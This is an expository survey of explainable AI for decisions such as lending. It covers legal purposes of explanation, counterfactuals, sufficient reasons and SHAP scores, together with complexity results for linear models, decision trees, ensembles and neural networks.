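Wachter and colleagues proposed three aims for explanations: to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union linked the GDPR's right of access to further purposes, including checking that personal data are accurate and having errors corrected. People who supervise a system have other needs, and each purpose requires its own guarantee.

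| Purpose | Guarantee that serves it | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Contest a decision | All counterfactuals that change only features the lender may not use, whether or not they are closest | If the rule also used nationality: whether a different nationality alone would have changed the result |
| Correct an error | The model's result on the corrected record; a sufficient reason made up of verified facts shows that no other correction matters | If the refused applicant truly has no steady income and no savings, correcting the entry on her guarantor gains her nothing |
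| Improve one's chances | The cheapest counterfactual that she can bring about | A steady income, if she can find a job |
| Oversee the system | A global explanation, alongside test results for the whole model | Income and default record fix the result with average probability 0.84 |

The closest counterfactual, the most popular of these explanations, is poorly suited to challenging a decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired with one more year of experience, and would also have been hired if he were white. If the extra year counts as the smaller change, a program that returns only the closest counterfactual will leave out the one about race. Kenji needs that one, because it could justify a demand for review even though it is not the smallest change. Huang and Grote conclude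 that a single counterfactual will not serve both to advise applicants and to support a challenge, since advice concerns features that people can change, and most of the features an employer may not use are ones they cannot.

Their proposal is demanding because someone must test combinations of forbidden features as well as each feature alone. A model might treat being white and being a man as irrelevant separately but favour white men. Three forbidden yes/no features give seven sets to test, including single features, and ten give 1,023. A damaging counterfactual also doesn't always win the case. Kyle Behm, whose lawsuit Huang and Grote discuss, was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. Besides showing that better test results would have got him an interview, he had to connect the results to his bipolar disorder and show that the disorder had no bearing on the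 work.

Oversight differs from the other purposes because it concerns whether anyone should use the model at all. Huang and Grote argue that experts must establish this from the model's overall record. Even an exact explanation of one refusal is weak evidence about the model's later decisions.

### Choices hidden in the translation

Even after a lender has settled on a definition, it must decide which inputs count as possible. "Every input *z*" includes applicants who could never exist. Suppose that guarantors in this market only back people who have collateral. Then a guarantor and savings already ensure approval, so "collateral" drops out of the three-item reason and leaves two items. Income and default record also form a two-item reason, so the smallest reason is no longer unique. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) handles such cases with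 functions that leave the output undefined for impossible inputs. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, add a second function, a *context indicator*, that marks each input as realistic or not. Somebody has to build that function, and the quality of the explanation depends on how accurately it marks the inputs.

Probabilities and scores are even more sensitive, because they depend on how common each input is. If nobody in the lender's market had ever defaulted, and the lender used that population instead of coin flips, the score for a clean default record would drop from 0.181 to zero without any change to the model.

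The guarantee also needs a definition of how difficult a change is. Artelt and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the application, although much software falls back on a standard mathematical distance. If we count the features that must change, the refused applicant needs one change to be approved through a steady income and three through the other route. But if she is a student with wealthy parents, they could pledge a flat, sign as guarantors and transfer savings within a week, long before she finds a permanent job. Features on different scales are also hard to compare. Barocas and colleagues describe two lenders who each scale features by the spread of their own data. One treats an extra year in a job as equivalent to $5,000 of income and the other as $10,000, so they may give the same person different advice.

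Finally, a counterfactual under the standard definition changes some features and holds all others constant, which people often cannot do. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who has savings but no collateral, and her closest counterfactual adds collateral. If she spends her savings on a car and offers it as collateral, the lender refuses her again because the savings have gone. Karimi and colleagues, whose work Huang and Grote summarise, therefore search for the easiest *action* that would change the decision, using a causal model of how each action affects other features. Such models are often unavailable and have to be estimated or drawn up by experts. Artelt and colleagues found no results on the computational complexity of causal counterfactuals, and called the gap "alarming". The complexity theorems on counterfactuals concern the version that ignores causes, which is not quite what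 an applicant needs.

A lender that makes these choices unsupervised can make them in its own favour and still give an accurate explanation. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a lender tells a refused customer what change would qualify her for a loan at a high interest rate, but not that a different change would qualify her for a cheaper one.

### Whether "meaningful" can be defined

Some lawyers and philosophers would object to formalising these legal demands at all. Barocas and colleagues warn that formalising "principal reasons" risks "a misleading degree of specificity", since legislators leave such terms open for later interpretation. "Meaningful" is even more open. The Court of Justice of the European Union noted that the Dutch and Portuguese texts of the GDPR stress that the information must be useful, the Romanian that it must be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish that it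 must be important, while the English and German words can mean both intelligible and valuable. The court treated these senses as complementary. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* (2024), a blog post that is otherwise optimistic about explaining algorithms, adds that a good explanation depends on who receives it. For example, most people can practise appearing more sociable in interviews, but advice to do so is almost useless to someone with crushing social anxiety. No condition on *f* and *x* alone can capture this dependence on the recipient. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definitions capture it, and offer them as one formal notion to compare with a subjective one.

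Nobody can check compliance with a duty that has no definite content. The Vienna court in CK's case had a related worry. It said a right to information would be "meaningless and useless" if she could not verify what the company told her, since any controller could then supply false information. The court was concerned about false statements rather than vague ones, but vagueness makes falsehood harder to catch. The refusal letter that cites a missing income is true on one reading and false on another, so a company that never says which reading it intends can always claim it meant the true one.

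The objection succeeds against any attempt to replace "meaningful" with a formula, but it is weaker against requiring a lender to state which guarantee its explanation carries, which inputs it treated as possible and how it measured the difficulty of a change. A judge can still find that a precise and correct explanation was useless to the person who received it. But if the lender's letter states that a steady income, with everything else unchanged, would have led to approval, anyone with access to the model can test that claim by running the model once.

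## The cost of exact reasons and counterfactuals, model by model

Checking a proposed counterfactual takes one run of the model, but finding one can take far more work, depending on the model. With a table of points, a lender can find the closest counterfactual about as fast as it can sort the features. With a small neural network, it may be hard to tell whether a refused applicant has any counterfactual. The difficulty of finding sufficient reasons varies differently across models. For a single decision tree, for example, the closest counterfactual is easy to compute, but the smallest sufficient reason is not.

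### A lender built from a puzzle

The earlier translation of the logic puzzle 3-SAT into a lender needs only a ReLU network with a single hidden layer, that is, one layer of units between the features and the output. To see it at work, take three letters and these four conditions:

1. *a*, or *b*, or *c*
2. not *a*, or *b*, or *c*
3. *a*, or not *b*, or *c*
4. *a*, or *b*, or not *c*

As before, each condition gets one hidden unit, with ReLU(*t*) short for max(0, *t*):

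- *u*₁ = ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*)
- *u*₂ = ReLU(1 − (1 − *a*) − *b* − *c*) = ReLU(*a* − *b* − *c*)
- *u*₃ = ReLU(*b* − *a* − *c*)
- *u*₄ = ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*)

The output is ½ − (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₃ + *u*₄), and the lender approves an application if the output is positive, so one broken condition is enough for a refusal.

| Application (*a*, *b*, *c*) | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | *u*₃ | *u*₄ | Output | Decision |
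|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −½ | Refuse |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −½ | Refuse |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −½ | Refuse |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −½ | Refuse |
| Any with two or three 1s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | Approve |

An applicant who answered no three times can't get the loan by changing one answer, because any single change satisfies the first condition but violates another. Changing any two answers gets her the loan, and her new answers solve the puzzle.

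There are four other conditions of this form on *a*, *b* and *c*, such as "not *a*, or not *b*, or *c*", which rules out (1, 1, 0). If they are added, every application breaks exactly one of the eight conditions, so the output is −½ for everyone and the applicant has no counterfactual.

A 3-SAT puzzle with three variables can be solved by checking the eight rows of its truth table. With sixty variables and 250 conditions, the table would have 2⁶⁰ rows, but the puzzle can still be turned into a network with only 250 hidden units. The network's approved applications correspond exactly to the puzzle's solutions, so deciding whether a refused applicant has any counterfactual is as hard as 3-SAT, even for networks with one hidden layer.

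The construction does not rely on unusual weights. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) points out that ReLU networks can imitate logical circuits of similar width and depth using only the weights −1, 0 and 1. The construction also needs few layers, which makes it difficult to show that deep networks are harder to explain than shallow ones. Barceló and colleagues showed this using *parameterised complexity*, which here measures how the required computation grows when the permitted number of changes stays small while the network gets larger. By this measure, finding the closest counterfactual is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. The result assumes that the weights have few digits and that a certain series of complexity classes keeps growing, as theorists believe.

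### Models with a shortcut

Linear models avoid this difficulty because each feature contributes to the score separately. Suppose a lender gives 5 points for a steady income, 4 for no past default, 3 for collateral, 2 for a guarantor and 1 for savings, and approves at 8 points. An applicant with all five has 15 points. The lender finds her closest counterfactual by removing her most valuable features first. She has 10 points without the steady income and 6 without the clean record as well, so two changes reverse the approval. The lender finds her smallest sufficient reason by keeping her most valuable features until they total at least 8 points on their own. Income and clean record make 9, so those two facts guarantee approval whatever her other features are. Barceló and colleagues prove that this greedy method always finds an optimum for a linear model, since replacing a more valuable feature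 with a less valuable one never helps.

For a decision tree, a program can visit each endpoint that has the opposite decision, count the answers on its path that differ from the applicant's, and keep the lowest count. This is feasible even with a million endpoints. Checking a proposed sufficient reason is just as easy. The program deletes the branches that contradict the listed facts and checks whether all the endpoints it can still reach have the same decision. Both tasks also take polynomial time for *free binary decision diagrams*, which are flow charts whose branches may rejoin but in which no question appears twice on one path.

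The shortcuts for single models do not work when several are combined. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding the closest counterfactual is NP-complete for ensembles of decision trees and for ensembles of linear models. The problem stays hard even when each model in the ensemble has constant size. The puzzle lender shows why this is plausible for trees, since each of its conditions could be an easy-to-read tree with at most three questions.

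The number of models matters a great deal for trees and very little for linear models. With a few trees, a program can go through every combination of endpoints. Three trees with 100 endpoints each have a million combinations, while 100 such trees have 10²⁰⁰. Bassan and colleagues find that several kinds of explanation take only polynomial time when the number of trees is small. But two linear models are enough to make explanation intractable. For example, one model can accept if a weighted sum is at least some target, and the other if it is at most the target. Both accept only when the sum equals the target, and deciding whether any choice of features achieves this is the *subset-sum problem*, which is NP-complete. This construction needs weights with many digits. For two tables with small whole numbers of points, a program could simply record the fewest changes that lead to each pair of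 totals.

### Why the smallest reason costs more

For a neural network, even checking a proposed sufficient reason is coNP-complete. Finding the smallest one also requires searching over sets of features, and Barceló and colleagues prove that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

Barceló and colleagues start their proof from a problem that Christopher Umans showed to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete in 2001. In this problem, a rule lists groups of facts, and any complete group leads to approval. The question is whether some *k* facts from the last group are enough to guarantee approval. They can be enough without completing that group, because other groups may cover the remaining cases. For example, if one group is an income with a guarantor and another is an income without one, the income alone guarantees approval. A network can encode such a rule, but an applicant's smallest reason might then include facts from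 outside the last group, which the original problem does not allow. To keep these outside facts from helping, the proof makes *k* + 1 copies of each one and requires approval under every copy of the rule. A reason with at most *k* facts uses no outside facts from at least one copy, so outside facts cannot help it guarantee approval.

Wäldchen and colleagues credit Eiter and Gottlob with proving in 1995, before anyone applied the result to machine learning, that finding small reasons of this kind is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Wäldchen and colleagues also show that, for circuits and networks, the exact problem is even harder when a reason has to determine the output only with a stated probability instead of with certainty.

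Finding the closest counterfactual is a problem in NP, so it can be translated into a single logical formula of moderate size and given to a SAT solver, which is software that searches for values that make such a formula true. Finding the smallest sufficient reason has no such translation unless Σ₂ᵖ equals NP.

Barceló and colleagues prove that the search over sets is NP-complete even for decision trees, where checking a reason is easy. Their construction uses graphs, but it can also be described with loan documents. A tree checks for sixty documents in a fixed order. At the first missing document, it checks whether the applicant has any document that the lender accepts in its place, and approves or refuses the loan on that basis alone. All the accepted substitutes for a document come later in the order, so the last document has none. An applicant who has all sixty documents gets the loan.

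Her path through the tree is a sufficient reason with sixty facts, and she can read it off without any computation. The smallest reason may be much shorter. If the last document can substitute for each of the others, it guarantees approval alone. A set of documents guarantees approval exactly when every document outside the set has a substitute inside it. Finding the smallest such set is the *dominating set* problem, which is NP-complete even for arrangements like this one. The tree is nevertheless small, with at most 1,830 questions, and no applicant has to answer more than sixty.

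So even when a model is easy to read, its shortest explanation can be hard to compute. A lender that uses a decision tree can show the applicant her path, or remove superfluous facts from it one at a time to get a subset-minimal reason, but it cannot efficiently find the smallest reason for every tree unless P = NP. This task is easier for linear models, but counting the inputs that a model accepts is easier for trees, so Barceló and colleagues find no overall ranking of the two.

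### Results by model

Results on random forests need some care because they concern two different tasks. One is deciding whether a given set of features is a *subset-minimal* sufficient reason, which *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) proves is Dᵖ-complete. The set must guarantee the decision, which is a coNP question, and removing any one feature must destroy the guarantee, which is an NP question. Dᵖ is the class of problems that combine one question of each kind. The proof builds a forest from a rule with *n* groups of facts. Each group gets a tree that votes yes when the group is complete, and *n* − 1 further trees always vote yes, so a single complete group gives yes a majority.

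Finding the *smallest* reason for a random forest's prediction is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as it is for neural networks. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) states this result, but Bassan and colleagues report a technical gap in an earlier proof, apparently the one in that paper. They supply a new proof that also covers ensembles of linear models.

Artelt and colleagues collect many of these results in a survey, but their table of sufficient reasons mixes the two tasks. It lists the Dᵖ result for random forests and a polynomial-time result for decision trees under *minimum* reasons. Barceló and colleagues' proof rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a smallest reason for a decision tree unless P = NP, so the entry for trees presumably refers to subset-minimal reasons. The table below separates the two tasks. A dash means that the listed sources give no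 result.

| Model | Is this set a sufficient reason? | Smallest sufficient reason | Closest counterfactual | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | Barceló and colleagues, 2020 |
| Decision tree or free binary decision diagram | Polynomial | NP-complete | Polynomial | Barceló and colleagues, 2020 |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | Barceló and colleagues, 2020; Wäldchen and colleagues, 2021, on weights of −1, 0 and 1 |
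| Tree ensemble | coNP-complete; Dᵖ-complete if the set must also be subset-minimal | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | Bassan and colleagues, 2025; Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021, on subset-minimal sets |
| Ensemble of linear models | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | Bassan and colleagues, 2025 |
| Nearest neighbours, binary features | — | NP-hard | NP-complete | Barceló, Kozachinskiy and others, 2025, as listed by Artelt and colleagues |
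| Linear model, plausible inputs only | — | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | *Hard to Explain*, 2024, as listed by Artelt and colleagues |

In the last row, explanations can be hard to compute even for a simple model, because the context indicator, which marks inputs as realistic or not, is assumed to be a ReLU network. Such a network can encode a hard puzzle. The lender's model might approve everyone with a steady income, but finding a *realistic* application with a steady income could require solving that puzzle. Simpler plausibility tests can take less computation, but a complicated one can take more than explaining the model itself.

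Applicants may also want advice that still holds after the lender updates its model. Finding such robust counterfactuals is NP-hard for ReLU networks, according to a 2024 result by Marzari and others that Artelt and colleagues list. Artelt and colleagues found no results on this problem for linear models or single trees.

### Settling for an approximate answer

A lender that cannot find the counterfactual requiring the least change might accept one that requires at most two or ten times as much. Artelt and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even this for every model of three common kinds.

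They use a formula from Wachter and colleagues that gives each changed input a total score: the squared gap between the model's output and the desired output, plus a multiple of the cost of the change. The best counterfactual has the lowest total. Let *n* be the size of the model and *p* any polynomial. If P ≠ NP and the features are binary, no polynomial-time method always gets within a factor of 2^*p*(*n*) of the lowest total for

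- ReLU networks with one hidden layer,
- additive tree models, which average the outputs of many trees, or
- nearest-neighbour models.

With *p*(*n*) = *n* and a model of size 100, the factor is more than 10³⁰.

Artelt and colleagues adapt the puzzle lender so that each broken condition adds a huge number *M* to the output, and they ask for an output of 0. If the puzzle has a solution, the matching application leaves no gap, so its total comes only from the changes and is at most some amount *C*. An application that breaks a condition has a total of at least *M*², and *M* is chosen so that *M*² exceeds 2^*p*(*n*) × *C*. Any method that stays within the promised factor must then return an application that breaks nothing, which solves the puzzle. Although *M* is enormous, its number of digits grows only polynomially, so the translation remains fast.

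For additive trees, the proof uses one small tree per condition. For nearest neighbours, it uses eight stored cases per condition, one for each setting of the condition's three letters, with every other feature set to ½. With *c* conditions, the model averages the *c* nearest cases, one matching case from each condition. Because the number of neighbours grows with the puzzle, this proof does not directly cover a lender whose model always uses five.

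An earlier bound is much weaker. According to Artelt and colleagues, Weng and others proved in 2018 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a counterfactual for ReLU networks within about ln *n* times the shortest distance, where *n* is the number of units. For a thousand units, that is about 7 times the shortest distance.

### A lender with approvals on file

The gap between 7 and 10³⁰ shows how strong the newer theorems are. The explanation below of why they are so strong is an inference from the published proofs and does not appear in any of the papers cited here.

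The exponential factor comes from the difficulty of finding any counterfactual at all. In the proof, *M* can be arbitrarily large because it is used only to make every failed attempt score far worse than every successful one. The successful attempts differ very little in score. If an applicant has *d* yes/no features, any approved application differs from hers in at most *d* places, and the closest one differs in at least one. So a lender that knows a single approved application already has a counterfactual that requires at most *d* times as many changes as the closest one. With sixty features the factor is at most 60, whatever the size of the network. If some changes are weighted more heavily than others, the factor is at most the total weight of the changes needed to reach the known case divided by the smallest weight of any single change.

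Any lender already in business has approved applications on file. It can run its current model on one of them to confirm the approval, then truthfully tell a refused applicant that those answers would have got her the loan. The inapproximability theorems do not rule this out. But advice to change forty answers out of sixty is of little use, so the remaining question is how far the lender can shorten the list of changes.

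Finding the shortest version is still NP-hard. Barceló and colleagues prove their result on networks using a problem in which an approved case is always obvious. In lending terms, the lender has a list of pairs of documents and requires at least one document from each pair. An applicant who supplies every document is always approved. An applicant who has supplied none wants to know the fewest that would be enough. This is the *vertex cover* problem, which is NP-complete.

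This lender is also *monotonic*, meaning that supplying more documents never hurts, a property that regulators and banks often like. Artelt and colleagues' survey lists monotonic models as having polynomial-time counterfactuals. That entry cannot refer to the fewest changes for every monotonic model, because finding them for this lender is impossible in polynomial time unless P = NP. It probably refers to counterfactuals from which no change can be dropped without losing the new decision.

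Approximate answers are easier to get here than exact ones. The applicant can take any pair from which she has neither document, add both, and repeat until no such pair is left. The shortest possible list must contain at least one document from each pair she used, so hers is at most twice as long. If the lender's lists contain more than two documents each, the problem becomes a form of *set cover*. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method for that problem can guarantee an approximation factor much below the natural logarithm of the number of lists. With one hidden unit per list, this limit is about the same size as the bound by Weng and others. A known approval therefore reduces the proven obstacle from an exponential factor to a logarithmic one, although it does not provide a method that achieves a logarithmic factor for every network.

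Nearest-neighbour models show the same split clearly. If the model copies the decision of the single nearest past case, any approved case in its memory will normally serve as a counterfactual. But finding the closest counterfactual is NP-complete when the features are binary.

The full difficulty returns when the applicant cannot change her application to match any approved case on file. Suppose the puzzle lender approves everyone who has been a customer for ten years, and applies its conditions only to the rest. An extra feature *z*, equal to 1 for these long-standing customers, is subtracted inside every hidden unit, so that *z* = 1 switches them all off. The lender may have many approved long-standing customers on file, but a newcomer needs an approved application with *z* = 0, and deciding whether one exists is 3-SAT again. An approved case therefore helps the applicant only if it matches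 her on whatever she cannot change, such as her age or a past default. A lender with many varied customers may well have such a case on file, but it is not guaranteed to.

### Measured amounts and causes

Income and age are amounts, not yes/no answers, so the proofs do not automatically carry over to them. If each of the puzzle lender's three features is ½, the terms of every condition add up to 1½, all the hidden units are 0, and the lender approves, even with all eight conditions in force. The network that refuses every yes/no application therefore has a counterfactual, but that counterfactual does not solve the puzzle.

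A designer can close this loophole by penalizing features that are not near 0 or 1. For a feature *a* between 0 and 1, the expression ReLU(*a*) − ReLU(2*a* − 1) is 0 at both ends and ½ in the middle. If the network subtracts three times this amount from its output for each feature, it approves only applications whose features are all near 0 or 1, and rounding them gives a solution of the puzzle. So networks can remain hard to explain with continuous features, although the proof needs this extra term.

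Results for other models are less complete. Artelt and colleagues describe continuous features as largely unexplored, with known guarantees that mostly depend on the search problem having *convexity*, a property that lets a method reach the best answer by steady improvement. Bassan and colleagues, however, write that their findings on ensembles extend to real-valued inputs. For nearest-neighbour models with continuous features, Artelt and colleagues' survey reports that finding the closest counterfactual takes polynomial time if distance is measured in a straight line, but is NP-complete if distance is measured by adding up the changes in each feature.

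The results on counterfactuals also ignore causal effects between features, such as the loss of savings when an applicant buys a car to use as collateral. The ordinary counterfactual problem is the special case of the causal one in which no feature affects any other, so the causal problem is at least as hard for networks and ensembles as the table indicates. It remains unknown whether counterfactuals for linear models and single trees can still be found efficiently when changing one feature can change others.

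## The cost of feature importance scores

A firm that has to explain a complicated model's decision often supplies a list of features with a score for each. The scores usually come from SHAP, a method and software package that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017 to compute or estimate Shapley values. American law requires the main factors behind a decision and sometimes their order, and such a list appears to provide both. Exact scores are intractable to compute for many models, including logistic regression, one of the simplest in common use. Even an exact score can mislead a person who wants to know what decided her case or what would change the outcome.

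### Why the scores contain a count

A feature's Shapley value averages the difference the feature makes to the model's output over every set of other features. Each score covers 16 such sets when the model has five features and 2⁵⁹, or about 5.8 × 10¹⁷, when it has sixty. Each set requires another average, over all possible applications that match the applicant's on the features in that set.

A shortcut would also have to solve a counting problem. The scores add up to the model's output for the applicant minus its average output, so anyone who has the scores and the model's output can work out the average. In the earlier five-fact example, the average was 11/32, so the lender approves exactly 11 of the 32 possible applications. Anyone who can compute the scores can therefore count the approved applications, and for many models that count is #P-hard. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based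 Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) uses this link to prove that computing the scores for those models is #P-hard too.

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove that, conversely, a fast method for computing the average output yields a fast method for computing the scores when features are independent. If each feature is fixed at the applicant's value with probability *q* and drawn at random otherwise, the average output is a mixture of the averages for all possible fixed sets. A set's weight depends only on its size, both in this mixture and in the Shapley formula. With *n* other features, computing the average output at *n* + 1 values of *q* gives enough equations to recover the total of the averages for each set size. Doing this with the feature of interest at each of its two values gives its score. *When is the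 Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (2025) extends the equivalence to other scores of this family and to scores for groups of features.

### A score for the total or for the decision

Van den Broeck and colleagues show that the scores can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and ensembles that average their trees' outputs, provided the features are independent. Arenas and colleagues prove the same for *deterministic and decomposable circuits*, a family of logical circuits that includes decision trees and free binary decision diagrams. In these circuits, the inputs to an "or" are never true together, so a program can add their probabilities. The inputs to an "and" share no features, so it can multiply their probabilities. If either property is missing, computing the scores is #P-hard. It is also #P-hard for rules of the form "approve if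 any of these groups of facts is complete", where the groups may overlap.

Shapley values are hard to compute for logistic regression, as Van den Broeck and colleagues show. The model adds up weighted features like a table of points, then converts the total into a probability with an S-shaped curve, which causes the difficulty. For the total itself, each feature's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that feature minus the average points for it. The American Official Interpretations accept this same calculation as one of the methods for finding principal reasons.

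But an applicant asks why a loan was refused, and the scores for a decision can rank features differently from the scores for the total. Take the earlier lender, whose five items earn 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points and which approves at 8. For an applicant with all five, the scores for the total rank the clean record, worth 4 points, above collateral, worth 3. The scores for the decision are equal, because no combination of the other features makes the extra point matter. A program can compute the decision scores quickly by keeping a tally of possible totals, but this method becomes too slow when the weights have many digits. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that computing the scores is #P-complete for the yes-or-no decisions of generalised additive models, which add up one function per feature and which many people consider readable.

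The same split also appears in tree ensembles. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that scores can be computed in polynomial time when the trees' numerical outputs are averaged, but are intractable when the trees vote on a decision. A lender with a large ensemble can therefore explain exactly why its risk estimate was high, but not, in general, why the estimate exceeded the cutoff.

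### What stands in for the missing features

Real features are not independent, so how hard SHAP scores are to compute depends on how the method fills in the features outside the fixed set. Suppose the set contains only "has savings". *Conditional* SHAP averages over past applicants who have savings. *Interventional* SHAP averages over all past applicants after changing each record to "has savings", even when the resulting combination of features is unlikely.

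Conditional SHAP scores can be intractable even in simple cases. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard when all features depend on one common feature, even for a model that only returns that feature's value. Computing them is #P-hard when the probabilities come from a data set, although the model's average output takes only a single pass through the data. However, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, found that conditional scores for decision trees take polynomial time if the features form a chain in which each depends only on the one before.

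Interventional scores are often easier to compute. Marzouk and colleagues compute them in polynomial time for trees, averaged ensembles and linear regression, whether the feature distribution comes from a data set or from a hidden Markov model, in which the features depend on a chain of unobserved states.

| What the scores explain | Independent features | Data set, interventional | Data set, conditional | Source |
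|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of linear regression, a decision tree or averaged trees | Polynomial | Polynomial | #P-hard | Van den Broeck and colleagues; Marzouk and colleagues |
| Decision of a voting tree ensemble | #P-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard | Van den Broeck and colleagues; Marzouk and colleagues |
| Probability from logistic regression | #P-hard | — | #P-hard | Van den Broeck and colleagues |
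| Output of a neural network with sigmoid units | #P-hard | Intractable | #P-hard | Van den Broeck and colleagues; Marzouk and colleagues |

Restricting a neural network can make its feature importance scores easier to compute. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) gives an efficient method for binarized neural networks, whose weights take only two values. The method works for any number of layers, provided that the network's width and number of active connections stay within fixed limits.

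### How TreeSHAP stays fast

Exact scores for tree ensembles usually come from TreeSHAP, an algorithm published by Lundberg and others in 2020. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), its running time grows with *T* × *L* × *D*², for *T* trees with *L* endpoints each and depth *D*. For 500 trees with 64 endpoints each and depth 6, that is about 1.15 million basic steps.

The most common version uses a rule described in *QuadraSHAP* (2026). At a question about a fixed feature, the applicant follows the branch that matches her answer. At any other question, she is split between the two branches in the same proportions as the training cases. The share of her that reaches an endpoint is therefore a product with one factor for each feature on the path, and other features don't affect it. If a share *a* of the training cases took the path's branch for a feature, that feature's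 factor can be written as *a* + *bz*, where *b* is 1 if her answer leads towards the endpoint and 0 if it leads away. Multiplying the factors gives a polynomial in which the coefficient of *zᵏ* is the sum of her shares over all sets of *k* fixed features. A path with twenty features has about a million such sets, but the program only multiplies twenty factors.

TreeSHAP is fast because it makes an assumption about the branches. Van den Broeck and colleagues point out that the true conditional scores are #P-hard to compute, so TreeSHAP must be computing something else. For example, suppose a lender approves applicants who have both collateral and a guarantor. Half of its past applicants had collateral, and 90 percent of those had a guarantor, compared with 10 percent of those without collateral. One decision tree checks collateral first and another checks the guarantor first, but both trees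 make the same decision in every case. For an approved applicant, TreeSHAP's rule gives 0.475 to whichever feature the tree checks first and 0.075 to the other. Under both the conditional and the interventional definitions, each feature scores 0.275.

TreeSHAP's other version avoids this by filling in missing features from a reference data set. It used to be slow for large data sets because the work grew with the number of applicants times the number of reference cases. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes methods whose work grows only with the sum of the two. For models that are not trees, *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) notes that people train a tree ensemble to imitate the model and run TreeSHAP on the imitation. The scores are then exact for the imitation, but how well they describe the original model depends on how closely the imitation matches it.

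*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that they largely duplicate each other. A lender that retrains its model may therefore have to reverse the order of two such features even though its decisions have hardly changed.

### Estimating the scores by sampling

A lender can estimate interventional scores for any model, even one with no shortcut for computing them. It draws a past applicant and a random order of the features, then replaces the past applicant's values with the present applicant's one by one in that order, running the model at each step. The change in output at each step estimates the score of the feature just replaced, and the lender averages these estimates over many such draws.

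*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) gives an error bound for this kind of sampling. If the output lies between 0 and *B*, there are *n* features and the lender uses *M* orders, then with probability at least 1 − δ every score is within

*B* √( 2 ln(2*n*/δ) / *M* )

of its true value. Suppose a lender with sixty features and an output between 0 and 1 wants all its scores to be within 0.01, with 95 percent confidence. It needs 2 ln(2,400) / 0.0001, or about 155,700 orders. Each order takes 61 runs of the model, which makes roughly 9.5 million runs. At 100,000 runs a second, that takes about a minute and a half. An error of 0.05 needs only about 380,000 runs, or four seconds.

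Better estimators exist. *Adalina* (2026) describes one whose number of runs grows in proportion to *n*, whereas the paper's bound for KernelSHAP, the package's general-purpose sampler, grows with *n* log *n*. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) describes a method that first fits a tree-based model to the sampled results. In its tests, the method could, with enough samples, cut the error by several orders of magnitude compared with an earlier leading method.

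These results are compatible with a theorem by Arenas and colleagues, who prove that under widely believed assumptions no efficient randomised method can approximate the scores for every rule of the form "approve if any of these pairs of facts is complete". Their theorem concerns error relative to the score's own size, while sampling limits the absolute error. An estimate within 0.01 is excellent for a score of 0.3 but useless for a score of 0.001, because it may get the sign wrong.

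Small differences in score matter when a law requires factors to be listed in order of importance, as the FCRA does. Arenas and colleagues also prove that, for rules built from groups of favourable facts, no efficient method can always determine which of two features has the higher score. Estimating scores by sampling to within 0.01 reliably separates the fourth factor from the fifth only if their scores differ by more than 0.02. When the gap is smaller, a lender could reasonably treat the factors as tied, although the FCRA wording quoted earlier doesn't provide for ties.

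Software with default settings may fall well short of such accuracy. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared the SHAP package's rankings with exact ones for 3,200 cases from six data sets with yes/no features. The package ordered every pair of features correctly in only 113 cases.

### Exact scores for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature *relevant* to a decision if it belongs to at least one subset-minimal sufficient reason. They show that an irrelevant feature can have an exact score above zero while a relevant one has a score of zero, and this is their main objection to the scores.

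Their simplest example can be restated as a lending decision. A lender requires payslips from employees and a tax return from everyone else. It refuses an employee who sent a tax return but no payslips. Her employment and the missing payslips guarantee the refusal, so the tax return is irrelevant, yet it gets an importance score of 1/8. The lender approves another employee, who sent both documents. Her employment gets a score of 0, although employment and payslips together guarantee her approval.

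A letter giving reasons for that refusal would not mislead the customer badly, since the tax return counts in her favour and would be left out. But a slightly different rule produces a misleading letter. Suppose a lender requires a steady income and either a clean record or a guarantor. It refuses an applicant who has a clean record but no income and no guarantor. An income alone would get her the loan, and a guarantor would make no difference whether or not she had an income. If the other features are coin flips, the missing income scores −5/12 and the missing guarantor −1/24. A letter that lists the negative factors in order would give "no guarantor" as her second reason.

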